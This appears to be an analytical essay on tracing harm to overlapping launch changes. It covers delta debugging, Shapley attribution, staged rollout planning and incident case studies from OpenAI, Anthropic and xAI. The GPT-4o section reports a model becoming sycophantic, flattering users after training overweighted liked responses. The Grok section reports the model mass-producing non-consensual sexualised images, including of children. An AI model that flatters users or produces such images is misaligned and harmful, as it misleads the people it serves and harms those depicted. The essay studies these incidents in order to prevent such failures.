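Testing each change in turn is slow when a launch contains hundreds of them. *Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes a faster method, delta debugging, for finding which changes made a program fail a test it used to pass. The method splits the changes into two halves and applies each half separately to the old version. If the program fails with one half applied, the search continues inside that half. If it passes with either half alone, the failure must depend on changes from both, so the method searches each half while keeping all of the other half applied.

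In Zeller's example with eight changes, the program fails only when it has both change 3 and change 6. For the assistant, change 3 could be support for the new audience's language, and change 6 could be the new feature.

| Test | Changes applied | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | Pass | |
| 2 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | Pass | The failure needs changes from both halves |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 5–8 | Pass | |
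| 4 | 3, 4 and 5–8 | Fail | One culprit is 3 or 4 |
| 5 | 3 and 5–8 | Fail | It is 3 |
| 6 | 1–4 and 5, 6 | Fail | The other is 5 or 6 |
| 7 | 1–4 and 5 | Pass | It is 6 |

Seven tests are enough, although eight changes have 256 possible combinations. Applying each change alone to the old version would have taken eight tests and found nothing. If a single change is responsible, even fewer tests are needed, since each round halves the number of changes that could be the cause.

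Zeller used delta debugging when a new release of GDB, a tool for finding faults in programs, stopped working with a graphical interface for it. The release had changed 178,000 lines of code, which Zeller's software grouped into 8,721 separate changes. Testing each one would have taken 37 days. Delta debugging found the cause in 470 tests and 48 hours, or 289 tests and 20 hours when the software kept related changes together. The failure came from a single line that changed "arguments" to "argument list" in a message, which the graphical interface could not interpret.

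The method is sure to find a minimal set of changes that cause the failure only if three conditions hold. Adding more changes to a failing version must never make it pass, there must be only one such set, and every combination of changes must produce a version that engineers can test. The last condition was the main difficulty with GDB, because many combinations would not build. If there are two independent faults, the method finds one of them, and the engineer can fix it and run the search again.

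Language models break a more basic assumption, that the same test always gives the same result. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent may pass a test and then fail it with no change to the system. A failure may come from a real defect, chance, the environment or a mixture of these. Suppose a stored request makes the assistant fail in 30 per cent of runs when both culprits are present. A single run of test 4 above would then pass 70 per cent of the time, and each pass would send the search in the wrong direction.

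Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026), in *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, faced this problem with a lift controller and a small mobile robot. They were shortening the sequence of events that led to a failure, such as a day of lift passengers, but the same logic applies to a bundled change. Their basic method runs each candidate sequence 30 times by default and uses statistical tests to check whether it fails in the same way as the original and about as often. If the assistant fails in 30 per cent of runs, the chance of seeing no failures in 30 runs is about one in 44,000.

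To avoid running every candidate thirty times, Valle and colleagues also tried running each one once and repeating it only if the original failure did not appear. This is sensible when failures have few other causes, because one failure is then good evidence that the candidate can trigger it, while one pass is weak evidence that it can't. The shortened sequences often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, which makes them useful for testing a repair.

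Delta debugging suits a stored request that fails fairly often. It does not suit a rate of 60 per million, because each test would need hundreds of thousands of sessions and the result would depend on what rate the developer counts as a failure. With a limit of 45 per million, only the combination of audience and feature fails, so the method returns both. With a limit of 25 per million, the feature fails on its own, since its rate among old users is 30 per million, so the method returns only the feature.

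### Dividing the rise with Shapley values

A company may want to divide the whole rise between the teams responsible, perhaps because each team has a limit on how many incidents it may cause. The drops from the two rollbacks can't serve as the shares because they add up to more than the whole rise, and adding the changes in sequence gives shares that depend on the order. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages each change's contribution over every possible order.

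For the assistant there are two orders. The audience adds 4 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, for an average of 17. The feature adds 10 or 36, for an average of 23. Together they make exactly 40. For a set *L* of changes, the share of change *l* is

share of *l* = sum over *S* of |*S*|! (|*L*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*L*|! × [*v*(*S* with *l*) − *v*(*S*)]

where *S* runs over every set of the other changes, |*S*| is the number of changes in it, and *v*(*S*) is the rise in the rate when only the changes in *S* are present. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the changes in *S* come before *l*. With two changes the shares equal the main effects, but with three or more they generally differ.

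Buchholz, Bellini and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Effect Attribution in Parallel Online Experiments*, list the properties that make this division attractive. The shares add up to the total, a change that never makes a difference gets nothing, and the numbering of the changes doesn't matter. If analysts divide two kinds of harm separately, each change's two shares add up to its share of the combined harm. The Shapley value is the only division with all four properties.

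Buchholz and colleagues applied a version of this approach to three experiments that Amazon Music ran in parallel for two weeks in July 2021, each showing new editorial content to a random group of users. Across all users, the click-through rate was 1.27 per cent lower than among people who saw none of the new content. Analysed separately, the experiments appeared to have similar effects (−1.33, −0.87 and −1.28 per cent), none of them statistically significant. About two thirds of users were in all three experiments, so each separate analysis mostly measured the effect of the same combination of content.

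The researchers then calculated Shapley values for each combination of experiments and weighted them by the proportion of users who had that combination. This gave −10.19 per cent for the first experiment, +7.93 for the second and +0.99 for the third, for a total of −1.27. They concluded that Amazon should disable the first experiment.

That conclusion goes further than the Shapley values can support. The first experiment's harm appeared in a small group of users who saw it alone and disappeared among those who saw all three experiments. The calculation gives the small group's result a lot of weight because it also uses that result to divide the effect on users who saw all three among the experiments. To predict what disabling the first experiment would do for most users, Amazon would need to compare users who saw all three with users who saw only the other two.

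The shares also depend on how the company counts its changes. Suppose the assistant's feature consists of two components, and neither has any effect without the other. If the company lists them as separate changes, the audience's share falls from 17 to 12.7 and the components get 13.7 each. The team that brought in the new users then gets less of the blame, even though the assistant is the same.

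The alternative is to leave the interaction undivided and report 4 incidents per million sessions for the audience alone, 10 for the feature alone and 26 for the two together. The table compares the possible reports in the same unit.

| Method | Audience | Feature | Joint | Sum | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add each change alone | 4 | 10 | – | 14 | Predicting a launch of one change without the other |
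| Remove each change | 30 | 36 | – | 66 | Deciding which change to withdraw |
| Shapley values | 17 | 23 | – | 40 | Dividing blame or costs |
| Separate effects and interaction | 4 | 10 | 26 | 40 | Planning a repair |

The figures 17 and 23 are reasonable for assigning blame, as long as everyone understands them as a convention. Averaging the two orders is fair if neither team had more reason to foresee the problem. But if the feature team knew that inexperienced users were about to arrive and the audience team had never heard of the feature, most people would want to divide the blame differently.

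For repair, the figures 4, 10 and 26 are much more useful than the Shapley values of 17 and 23. From them, an engineer can calculate that withdrawing the feature would remove 10 + 26 = 36 incidents per million, which nobody could work out from the Shapley values. They also give the engineer a reason to look for a repair that keeps both changes, such as a tutorial that new users must finish before they can use the feature. If the tutorial worked perfectly, it would prevent 260 incidents a week. An engineer who saw only the Shapley values might instead spend the time on faults in the feature that affect everyone.

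All these reports except the first two need all four rates. After a fully bundled launch, the developer has to recover the missing rates through rollbacks or staggered comparisons before it can calculate anything.

### What caused a particular incident

Someone who lost money in one of the 600 incidents will want to know what caused that incident. Lawyers often begin with the but-for test, in which they ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's action. Pietrantuono and colleagues propose asking the same question about software, such as whether an outage would have happened if a certain feature flag had stayed off.

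The but-for test gives awkward results when changes combine. If an incident happened because a newcomer misunderstood the new feature, removing either the newcomer or the feature would have prevented it, so both are but-for causes. If the new feature and the new audience's habits would each have caused the incident alone, removing only one would not have prevented it, so neither counts as a cause under the test.

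The four rates are not enough to sort the 600 incidents by cause, even if neither change ever prevents an incident. Splitting the total by those rates gives 200 incidents that would have happened anyway, 40 from the audience, 100 from the feature and 260 from the combination. But some of the 40 and the 100 may be the same sessions, in which either change would have been enough. If all 40 are among the 100, then 300 incidents needed both changes, and the four rates are exactly the same.

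The uncertainty is greater if a change can also prevent incidents, as the launch as a whole may have done. The feature may have prevented none of the 240 incidents a week that the new audience would have had without it, and caused another 360. Or it may have prevented all 240 and caused 600 new ones. The chance that the feature caused a randomly chosen incident is therefore between 60 and 100 per cent, and the rates cannot be used to identify which incidents it caused.

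Evidence about the session itself can be more informative. If the assistant could not make payments before the launch, the feature was a but-for cause of every payment it sent to the wrong account. In less obvious cases, the developer can replay the stored session many times with the feature on and off. If the assistant fails in 30 of 100 replays with the feature and 3 of 100 without it, the chance that the feature caused the original failure is at least about 90 per cent (1 − 3/30), assuming the replays match the original conditions.

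*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cautions that the world may change between attempts, so a repeated run can succeed for reasons unrelated to the suspected cause. For example, the text of a web page or the balance in the user's account may be different. The order of events in a log can also mislead, because when several agents work in parallel, the one that finishes last may appear responsible for a conflict that another created.

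*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends using automated attribution to decide which cases or steps people should examine first, and leaving the verdict to a person. It also recommends naming the action and the exact change of state it caused. For example, "The new feature caused the mistaken payment" is too vague to check, but an engineer can confirm in the log that the feature copied the account number from an old invoice into the payment form, then reproduce and repair the fault.

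## AI incidents in which several changes overlapped

Companies that investigate real incidents rarely have all four of the rates in the assistant's table. They usually have dates, complaints, logs and the results of any tests they ran before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed accounts of three incidents in which several changes overlapped. Journalists and researchers have documented a fourth, on the social network X.

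The assistant's new audience and new feature interact, but overlapping changes do not always interact. Suppose instead that the new audience added 4 incidents per million sessions and the feature added 36, no matter who used it. The rate would still rise from 20 to 60, and the weekly totals would look the same. But a tutorial for newcomers would be a poor fix, because experienced users would have just as much trouble with the feature.

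### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter users and agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small adjustments to a model's training separately, then combines them and evaluates the combined model. This update combined several changes, including ones intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

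One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

OpenAI tested the changes in combination. Offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Those users were also more likely to return to the chatbot every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

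OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its launch process, although its staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the new model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the results with users were good. People in the A/B test may have liked the model partly because it flattered them, which would have improved its test results.

Users complained immediately. When one jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

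OpenAI's explanation changed over the following week. On April 29, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Three days later, its "early assessment" was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have made the model too sycophantic when combined. It believed the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later reported a simpler explanation from OpenAI's teams, who had traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

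An invented example shows how changes could look harmless separately but do harm together. Suppose the main reward signal scores a flattering answer 1 point below an honest one, and two new signals each score it 0.6 points above. With either new signal alone, the honest answer still wins by 0.4 points. With both, the flattering answer wins by 0.2, and training pushes the model towards flattery. The scores add up, but the two changes interact in their effect on behaviour, which shifts only when both signals are present. A single new signal that scored the flattering answer 1.2 points above the honest one would cause the same behaviour.

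OpenAI does not appear to have published a breakdown that would distinguish between these possibilities. Producing one would require a full factorial experiment on sycophancy, with at least eight versions of the model to cover the three changes OpenAI named. Its earlier tests of the separate changes probably can't replace that experiment, because a change could do well on all of them and still make the model more sycophantic. OpenAI did find that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it had no evidence of a general effect.

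The version OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, which limits what the rollback can show. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back any further and lose that version's gains in maths, science and coding. Comparing the two versions would show how much sycophancy the April update added, but not what caused the sycophancy already in the restored version. OpenAI had also changed the system prompt the night before the rollback, so any improvement early that week had two possible causes.

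### Three faults in Claude in August and September 2025

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had become worse or inconsistent. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the complaints to three faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Models | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | August 5 | Some requests went to servers set up for much longer texts | Sonnet 4 | September 4–18 |
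| Output corruption | August 25 | Odd characters sometimes appeared, such as Thai or Chinese in English answers | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | By September 2 |
| Token-selection fault | August 25–26 | The model sometimes failed to consider the most likely next token (a short piece of text) | Haiku 3.5, probably some of Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4–12 |

Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics did not detect the decline. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a test that scores only the final answer may miss them.

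The complaints were confusing because the faults had different symptoms and affected different platforms at different rates. Routing was also "sticky", so if one message went to the wrong server, the next ones probably did too. One person could have a long run of bad answers while a colleague using the same model noticed nothing. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message, although misrouting affected at most 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour.

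Before that worst hour, Anthropic had made a fourth change. On August 29, it changed its load balancing, the way it spreads requests across servers. The routing error had initially affected about 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, but by August 31 the share had reached 16 per cent. Complaints jumped on August 29, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with such a routine change.

The routing error and the load-balancing change probably interacted. The routing error alone would presumably have kept misrouting about 0.8 per cent of requests. With the load-balancing change alone, or with neither, presumably no requests would have been misrouted. With both, the rate reached 16 per cent in the worst hour. On those assumptions, the interaction is 15.2 percentage points, though using the worst hour exaggerates it. An engineer who undid the load-balancing change would have removed 95 per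 cent of the misrouting, and might then have stopped looking for the original error.

The token-selection fault also needed two conditions. A compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a chip, contained a bug that could discard the most likely token. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for what seemed to be a different problem, and it happened to hide the compiler bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August 2025 because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. Anthropic then switched to an exact method of selecting tokens, since restoring the workaround would have hidden the bug again, and began working with the compiler's developers on a repair.

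*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, says that detailed user reports helped the company isolate the faults. By September 9, Anthropic had identified and resolved two of them but was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. Its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, particularly when users had not submitted them as feedback. The token-selection fault was especially hard to find because it could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were running.

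Anthropic did not publish an estimate of how much worse each fault made Claude's answers. It also never reproduced the token-selection fault in Sonnet 4, but rolled back the change there as a precaution. Sonnet 4 may have had all three faults at once in late August, so a bad answer could have come from any of them.

Users also had no stable period for comparison. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, as saying that the service had already had capacity and reliability problems for much of July and August. Some users may have suspected that Anthropic was lowering the quality of answers to save computing power. The company denied ever doing this and said that none of the three faults came from heavy demand.

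### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Anthropic had a similar problem with Claude Code the following spring. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced users' complaints to three changes in Anthropic's own products. Companies that used the models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected, which helped to rule out a fault in the models.

On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium because some users had waited so long that the program seemed frozen. On March 26, the company released a change meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the deletion to repeat on every later turn, so Claude kept losing track of why it had done things. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited Claude to 25 words between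 tool calls and 100 words in most final answers.

All three changes had done well in testing. At medium effort, Claude had been slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. The change to stored reasoning had passed several reviews and automated tests, and staff had used it without noticing the bug. Anthropic had tested the word limits internally for several weeks and found no decline.

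Anthropic's dates show which changes were active at each point:

| Period in 2026 | Lower default effort | Reasoning bug | Word limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4–25 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26 – April 6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 7–9 | No | Yes | No |
| April 10–15 | No | No | No |
| April 16–19 | No | No | Yes |

Only the lower effort and the reasoning bug overlapped, for about 12 days. Each change was active alone for at least a few days, and for almost a week none of them was active. This separation provides much better evidence than a bundled launch does, but investigators could make this table only after they had found the causes. Until then, the complaints looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

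The periods are also less distinct than they appear in the table. Users could choose their own effort setting, and the reasoning bug affected only sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The word limits took effect on the same day that a new model, Opus 4.7, was released.

Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug hard to reproduce. One changed how messages queued on the servers and ran only inside Anthropic. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, and it happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tested the public version. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic failed to catch the problems partly because its staff and customers used different versions of the program. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

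After each deletion, the bug also kept the service from reusing stored work from earlier requests. Anthropic believes this is why some people complained of reaching their usage limits sooner than expected. A team that sorted complaints by symptom might have looked for two separate faults.

Anthropic found the effect of the word limits by ablating the system prompt and running a wider set of tests than it had used before the release. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A drop on one test out of many could be chance, but this is less likely when both models show it. Because Opus 4.6 had been in use since February, its drop also shows that the new model was not the only cause.

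Anthropic says the word limits did harm in combination with other prompt changes. It gives no results for those other changes, so the size of any interaction is unknown. It also gives no comparable figure for the lower effort or the reasoning bug, so people outside the company can't tell which of the three did the most damage.

Users' evidence does not settle which change was responsible. According to a widely shared analysis described by LeadDev and attributed to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, Claude had become less likely to read files before acting. Either lower effort or lost reasoning could have caused this. Fortune (2026) reports that some users felt the company had dismissed their complaints, and that at least one doubted that its explanation was complete.

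### Grok's image editing on X

The changes at OpenAI and Anthropic mainly involved features and infrastructure. In the case of Grok, audience and volume grew as well.

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. X users can ask it questions in public posts, and it replies publicly. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a policy brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that xAI introduced a "spicy mode" for adult content on Grok's own website in August 2025. On X, requests for Grok to undress people in photographs escalated throughout December.

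X then made editing easier with an "edit image" button, which appeared in late December according to *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026), and on December 29 according to The Independent. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reports that the image features on X were at first free, with daily limits. On December 31, Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini.

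Use of Grok to produce images grew about 14-fold. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from December 31.

Little is public about what X tested beforehand. In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks and submitted a required report before adding Grok's functions (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). AI Forensics notes that X's published risk assessments had named generative AI as a significant source of risk but had not explicitly mentioned Grok. In December 2026, Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) still described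 the investigation as a critical test of how the EU enforces its law.

The harm was clear, but estimates of its size differ. Conger and colleagues conservatively estimated that 41 per cent of the 4.4 million images, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, used a broader definition that included men and children, and estimated 65 per cent, or about 3 million. It also found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000, from which it estimated that Grok had produced more than 23,000 such images. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

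Much of the increase in harm may have come from the larger number of images. AI Forensics collected 20,000 of Grok's images between December 25 and January 1, and 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing. If the share was already that high before the surge, it could not have doubled, while the number of images grew 14-fold. But the sample includes the first two days of the surge, so the earlier share could have been lower.

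Separating the effect of the button from that of Musk's posts is harder, because they came only two days apart. If the button launched on December 29, its first two days fall within the earlier nine-day total, so Grok posted at most about 156,000 images a day on those two days, compared with an average of about 490,000 a day from December 31. Most of the growth came after Musk's posts, but that does not prove the posts caused it. People may have needed a few days to discover the button, and news coverage and the holidays could also have contributed. The totals count only images that Grok's public account posted, so they may leave out edits that people made in other ways.

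### What the restrictions on Grok revealed

X first restricted the audience. On January 8 or 9, Grok began telling people who asked for images in public replies that they needed a paid subscription. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they called the restriction "insulting" and "not effective". Ars Technica's *X’s half-assed attempt to paywall Grok doesn’t block free image editing* confirmed that people without a subscription could still edit images on X in other ways.

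The paywall still significantly reduced the number of images from Grok's public account. AI Forensics found that verified users made 22 per cent of the images before the paywall and virtually all of them after it. If those users had kept making images at the same rate, the total would have fallen by 78 per cent.

X next restricted the feature itself, announcing in mid-January that it had blocked the editing of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. TechSpot quotes the company as saying that the block applied to all users, including paying ones.

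By January 13–14, the share of images showing minimal clothing had fallen from about half to below 10 per cent. The paywall alone could explain this only if, before it was introduced, fewer than 10 per cent of verified users' images had shown minimal clothing, compared with about 65 per cent of other people's. That seems unlikely, and AI Forensics took the fall as a sign that X had added safeguards. The block may have begun before X announced it on January 14, or X may have added other filters without announcing them.

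Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website, so they serve as an accidental comparison group. Desmarais (2026) reports on a mid-January analysis in which an overwhelming majority of the content people had made with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity. According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a reporter from The Verge got Grok to undress him in photographs without paying, in the app, on the website and through the chatbot interface on X. These results show that xAI had not removed the ability to make such images from Grok as a whole. The comparison is not a fair test of the safeguards, because app users may want more explicit images than X users do.

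The harm on X probably depended on a combination of a permissive image tool, free access and public posting. The website had offered adult content since August without a surge like the one on X. But private images are much less likely to attract complaints, so some of the difference may be that people noticed fewer of them.

### Which changes interacted

| Changes | Relationship | Main evidence |
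|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's training changes | Possibly interacted | OpenAI's early assessment, without separate measurements |
| Claude's routing error and new load balancing | Probably interacted | Misrouting rose from 0.8 to 16 per cent |
| Claude's compiler bug and the removal of the workaround | Interacted | The workaround had hidden the bug |
| The three Claude faults of 2025 | Overlapped | Separate causes and separate repairs |
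| Claude Code's reasoning bug and display change | Interacted | The display change suppressed the bug |
| The three Claude Code changes of 2026 | Mostly overlapped | Separate causes, and only two were active together |
| Grok's editing tools, free access and publicity | Probably interacted | Use surged after all three came together |

The lower effort and the reasoning bug in Claude Code overlapped for 12 days and could have interacted. Losing earlier reasoning might do more harm to a model that thinks less, or it might do less harm because there is less reasoning to lose. Anthropic published nothing that would show which is true.

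In both interactions that made Claude worse in 2025, one cause was a fault that nobody knew about, so engineers could not have included the routing error or the compiler bug as a factor in a factorial design. A canary release of the new load balancing could still have revealed the problem, since the routing error was already in the live service, but only if engineers had measured how many requests went to the wrong servers.

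When faults overlap, a successful repair can look like a failure. Anthropic stopped the output corruption by September 2, but people whose requests were still going to the wrong servers would have noticed little improvement. When changes interact, one repair may instead remove nearly all the symptoms and leave a hidden fault for a later change to expose.

OpenAI and Anthropic are describing their own failures, and outsiders don't have the data to check most of what they say. Both accounts include embarrassing details, which makes them more credible. But OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone created a Slack channel to discuss it. Companies are also more comfortable saying that many reasonable changes combined badly than that managers overruled a warning,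 though both could be true of the April update.

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort after its own tests had shown slightly less intelligent results at the lower setting. Its statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is accurate if it refers only to the underlying models, but customers who kept the default would have had a worse product because of a deliberate decision.

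The evidence on Grok has the opposite weakness, because it comes almost entirely from outsiders. X and xAI did not respond to Conger and colleagues, who could count public images but could not see how people had requested them. X's logs should show how many images came from the new button and when each filter took effect, but the company does not appear to have published this information.

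## Planning an expansion so that its evidence can be read

The companies in those cases had to work out afterwards which change had caused the harm. A developer that prepares for this question before expanding can measure the missing rates during the expansion, often within a few weeks.

### The plan

The developer should write the plan down before admitting any new users. It has seven steps:

1. List every axis that will change, including changes other teams are making in the same weeks.
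2. Name the pairs of changes that could plausibly affect each other, and say how.
3. Choose which cells to open.
4. Work out how many sessions each cell needs.
5. Give every change its own off switch.
6. Keep a holdback after the launch.
7. Decide what result would stop the expansion and what would restart it.

For the assistant, the list of axes should cover the model version, the system prompt and any new way of reporting problems, as well as audience, features and volume. The three main axes form three pairs:

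| Pair | How they could affect each other | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Audience and feature | Newcomers may misunderstand a feature that experienced users handle well | Opens all four cells |
| Feature and volume | The feature may use so much computing power that the service slows in heavy traffic | Raises volume separately and watches users who lack the feature |
| Audience and volume | Newcomers may arrive faster than support staff can help them | Assumes the effect is small, and records the assumption |

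The developer can hardly remove new users once they have joined, so it has a reason to add them gradually even if it releases the feature quickly.

### How long the assistant's test would take

Detecting the interaction between audience and feature takes about 1.56 million sessions in each of the four cells, or 6.2 million in total. Collecting them takes about six weeks at the old volume of 1 million sessions a week. At the new volume it takes less than five days, but ten times as many sessions a week are exposed to any problem.

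The test causes about 209 incidents at either volume, because it needs the same number of sessions. High volume is more dangerous mainly when people are slow to notice harm. If the developer hears about incidents two weeks late, another 67 will happen in the meantime at the old volume and 670 at the new one.

Four equal cells aren't quite realistic at either volume. At the old volume, the developer would have to turn away half of the existing users' sessions. At the new volume, it would need 5 million sessions a week from existing users, who supply only 1 million. The developer could instead admit just enough new users to match the existing ones, or launch to everyone and switch the feature on for a random half of each audience.

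| Plan | Sessions a week | Time to detect the interaction | Incidents by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four equal cells, old volume | 1 million | 6 weeks | 209 |
| Four equal cells, new volume | 10 million | 4–5 days | 209 |
| Four equal cells, as many new users as old | 2 million | 3 weeks | 209 |
| Full launch, feature for a random half | 10 million | 10 days | 555 |
| Audience first, then feature | 2 million | 3 weeks | 209 |
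| Feature first, then audience | 2 million | Never | – |
| Bundled launch | 10 million | Never | 600 a week |

A developer that changes one thing at a time can still estimate the interaction between audience and feature, meaning how differently the feature affects new and old users, provided that the audience expands first and the logs separate the two groups. The developer then observes both groups without the feature and later with it. A holiday that affects everyone equally would distort the estimate of the feature's own effect, but not the estimate of the interaction. If the feature comes first, the developer never observes new users without it.

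If a developer measured each step before taking the next, it would need 43 million sessions to detect the new audience's small effect. Collecting them would take about five months at 2 million sessions a week, and the developer would still know nothing about how newcomers use the feature.

The best choice for the assistant is probably one of the two practical versions, depending on how bad a typical incident is. If it is a clumsy email, the full launch with a random switch is better, because it serves everyone sooner and gives an answer in ten days. If it is a payment that nobody can recover, the developer should choose the version that takes three weeks.

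### Deciding in advance when to stop

Suppose small trials of each change have led the developer to expect 34 incidents per million sessions among new users with the feature. It could adopt a rule to pause if that group reaches 70 incidents before it reaches 1.56 million sessions.

If the true rate is 34 incidents per million sessions, the chance of a needless pause is about 1.5 per cent. If it is 60, the cell will almost certainly reach the limit, typically after about 16 days at half a million sessions a week. At 300, it would take about three days. Because the rule sets one limit on a running total, engineers can check the total every hour without raising the chance of a needless pause. These figures assume that incidents are independent, so a burst from a single fault should count as one incident.

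Some harms need their own rule. For example, the developer might decide to pause after a single mistaken payment above a certain amount, whatever the overall rate of mistakes.

Writing the rule down matters because a team that wants to launch can usually find a reason not to count some of the 70 incidents. The team also needs a condition for restarting. If it adds a tutorial, it could give it to a random half of the new users who have the feature. Distinguishing a rate of 34 incidents per million sessions from a rate of 60 takes about 1.1 million sessions in each group, or just over two weeks if each group has half a million sessions a week.

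### The case for bundling

Companies have good reasons to launch several changes together. One is that staggering them delays the benefits to users. If the assistant runs at 2 million sessions a week for three weeks when it could have run at 10 million, people miss out on 24 million sessions. Delay is worse if the product prevents harm. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 82 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. If that is right, and the rides replace trips by human drivers, postponing them means that more people get hurt.

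This objection is strong against five months of cautious steps but much weaker against a full launch that admits everyone on the first day and withholds one feature from a randomly chosen half of them for ten days.

Some features are also of little use separately. KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport* describes Waymo opening freeway routes and airport trips to selected riders on the same day. Many riders would probably see little point in an airport trip that avoided freeways. In such a case, the developer can at best treat the features as one change, compare having both with having neither, and accept that it cannot divide the effect between them. It should first check that the features are useless apart, because features that are merely better together can still be turned on separately.

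Another argument is that models change too quickly for slow tests. If a developer replaces its model every two months, a six-week test will be out of date soon after it ends. If the model is replaced during the test, the comparison stays fair as long as both groups switch at the same time, but the result is then an average over two models. The developer can avoid this by keeping the model fixed for ten days or three weeks, or by randomizing access to the new model separately. No design can guarantee that the result will hold for the next model, so the developer should keep a holdback and measure again.

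Perhaps the best argument for testing changes together is that the developer has to test the final combination anyway. If the assistant had only 21 incidents per million with both changes, the developer would have little need to know the other rates. When most bundles are harmless, it is efficient to test each bundle as a whole and test its changes separately only if it causes trouble.

The remaining risk is that a new model may prevent as many incidents as a new feature adds, making the bundle look harmless until someone replaces the model. For minor changes, this risk is probably worth taking.

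Most of these arguments support a single launch date. A developer can launch all the changes on the same day and still put each one behind its own randomized switch, so that it can separate their effects if incidents rise.

### Cells to leave closed

Some combinations should not be opened just to learn about them. In California, Waymo requires account holders to be at least 18. Before approving a larger service area in August 2026, the state's Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how it keeps unaccompanied children out of its cars, according to the commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Filling a gap in the safety data would not justify the risk of a trial with unaccompanied children or the breach of Waymo's own rules.

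The law prevents companies from freely trying other combinations. In California, for example, a company cannot try driverless cars in a new area without prior approval from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

The developer also should not switch off a proven safeguard, such as a fraud check, just to measure its effect more precisely. It could compare two versions of the check instead.

When a combination is too dangerous to test live, the developer can replay stored requests or have its staff use the feature with fake money. This evidence is weaker, since staff behave differently from customers. The developer should also keep the combination closed to customers, because the risk that rules out 100,000 test sessions also rules out 10 million sessions a week.

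Ethical concerns are seldom the reason a bundled launch leaves a combination untested. The assistant's launch left out new users without the new feature, a combination that, at 24 incidents per million, is much safer than the one the developer launched.

### What a safety case can claim

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. For a system that is expanding, the context should be the cells the developer has observed. If the developer has only tested each change separately, on 1.56 million sessions, and now wants to combine them, that context would not include the combination.

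| Cell | Incidents observed | What the safety case can say |
|---|---|---|
| New users, old features | 37 | The rate is probably between 17 and 33 per million |
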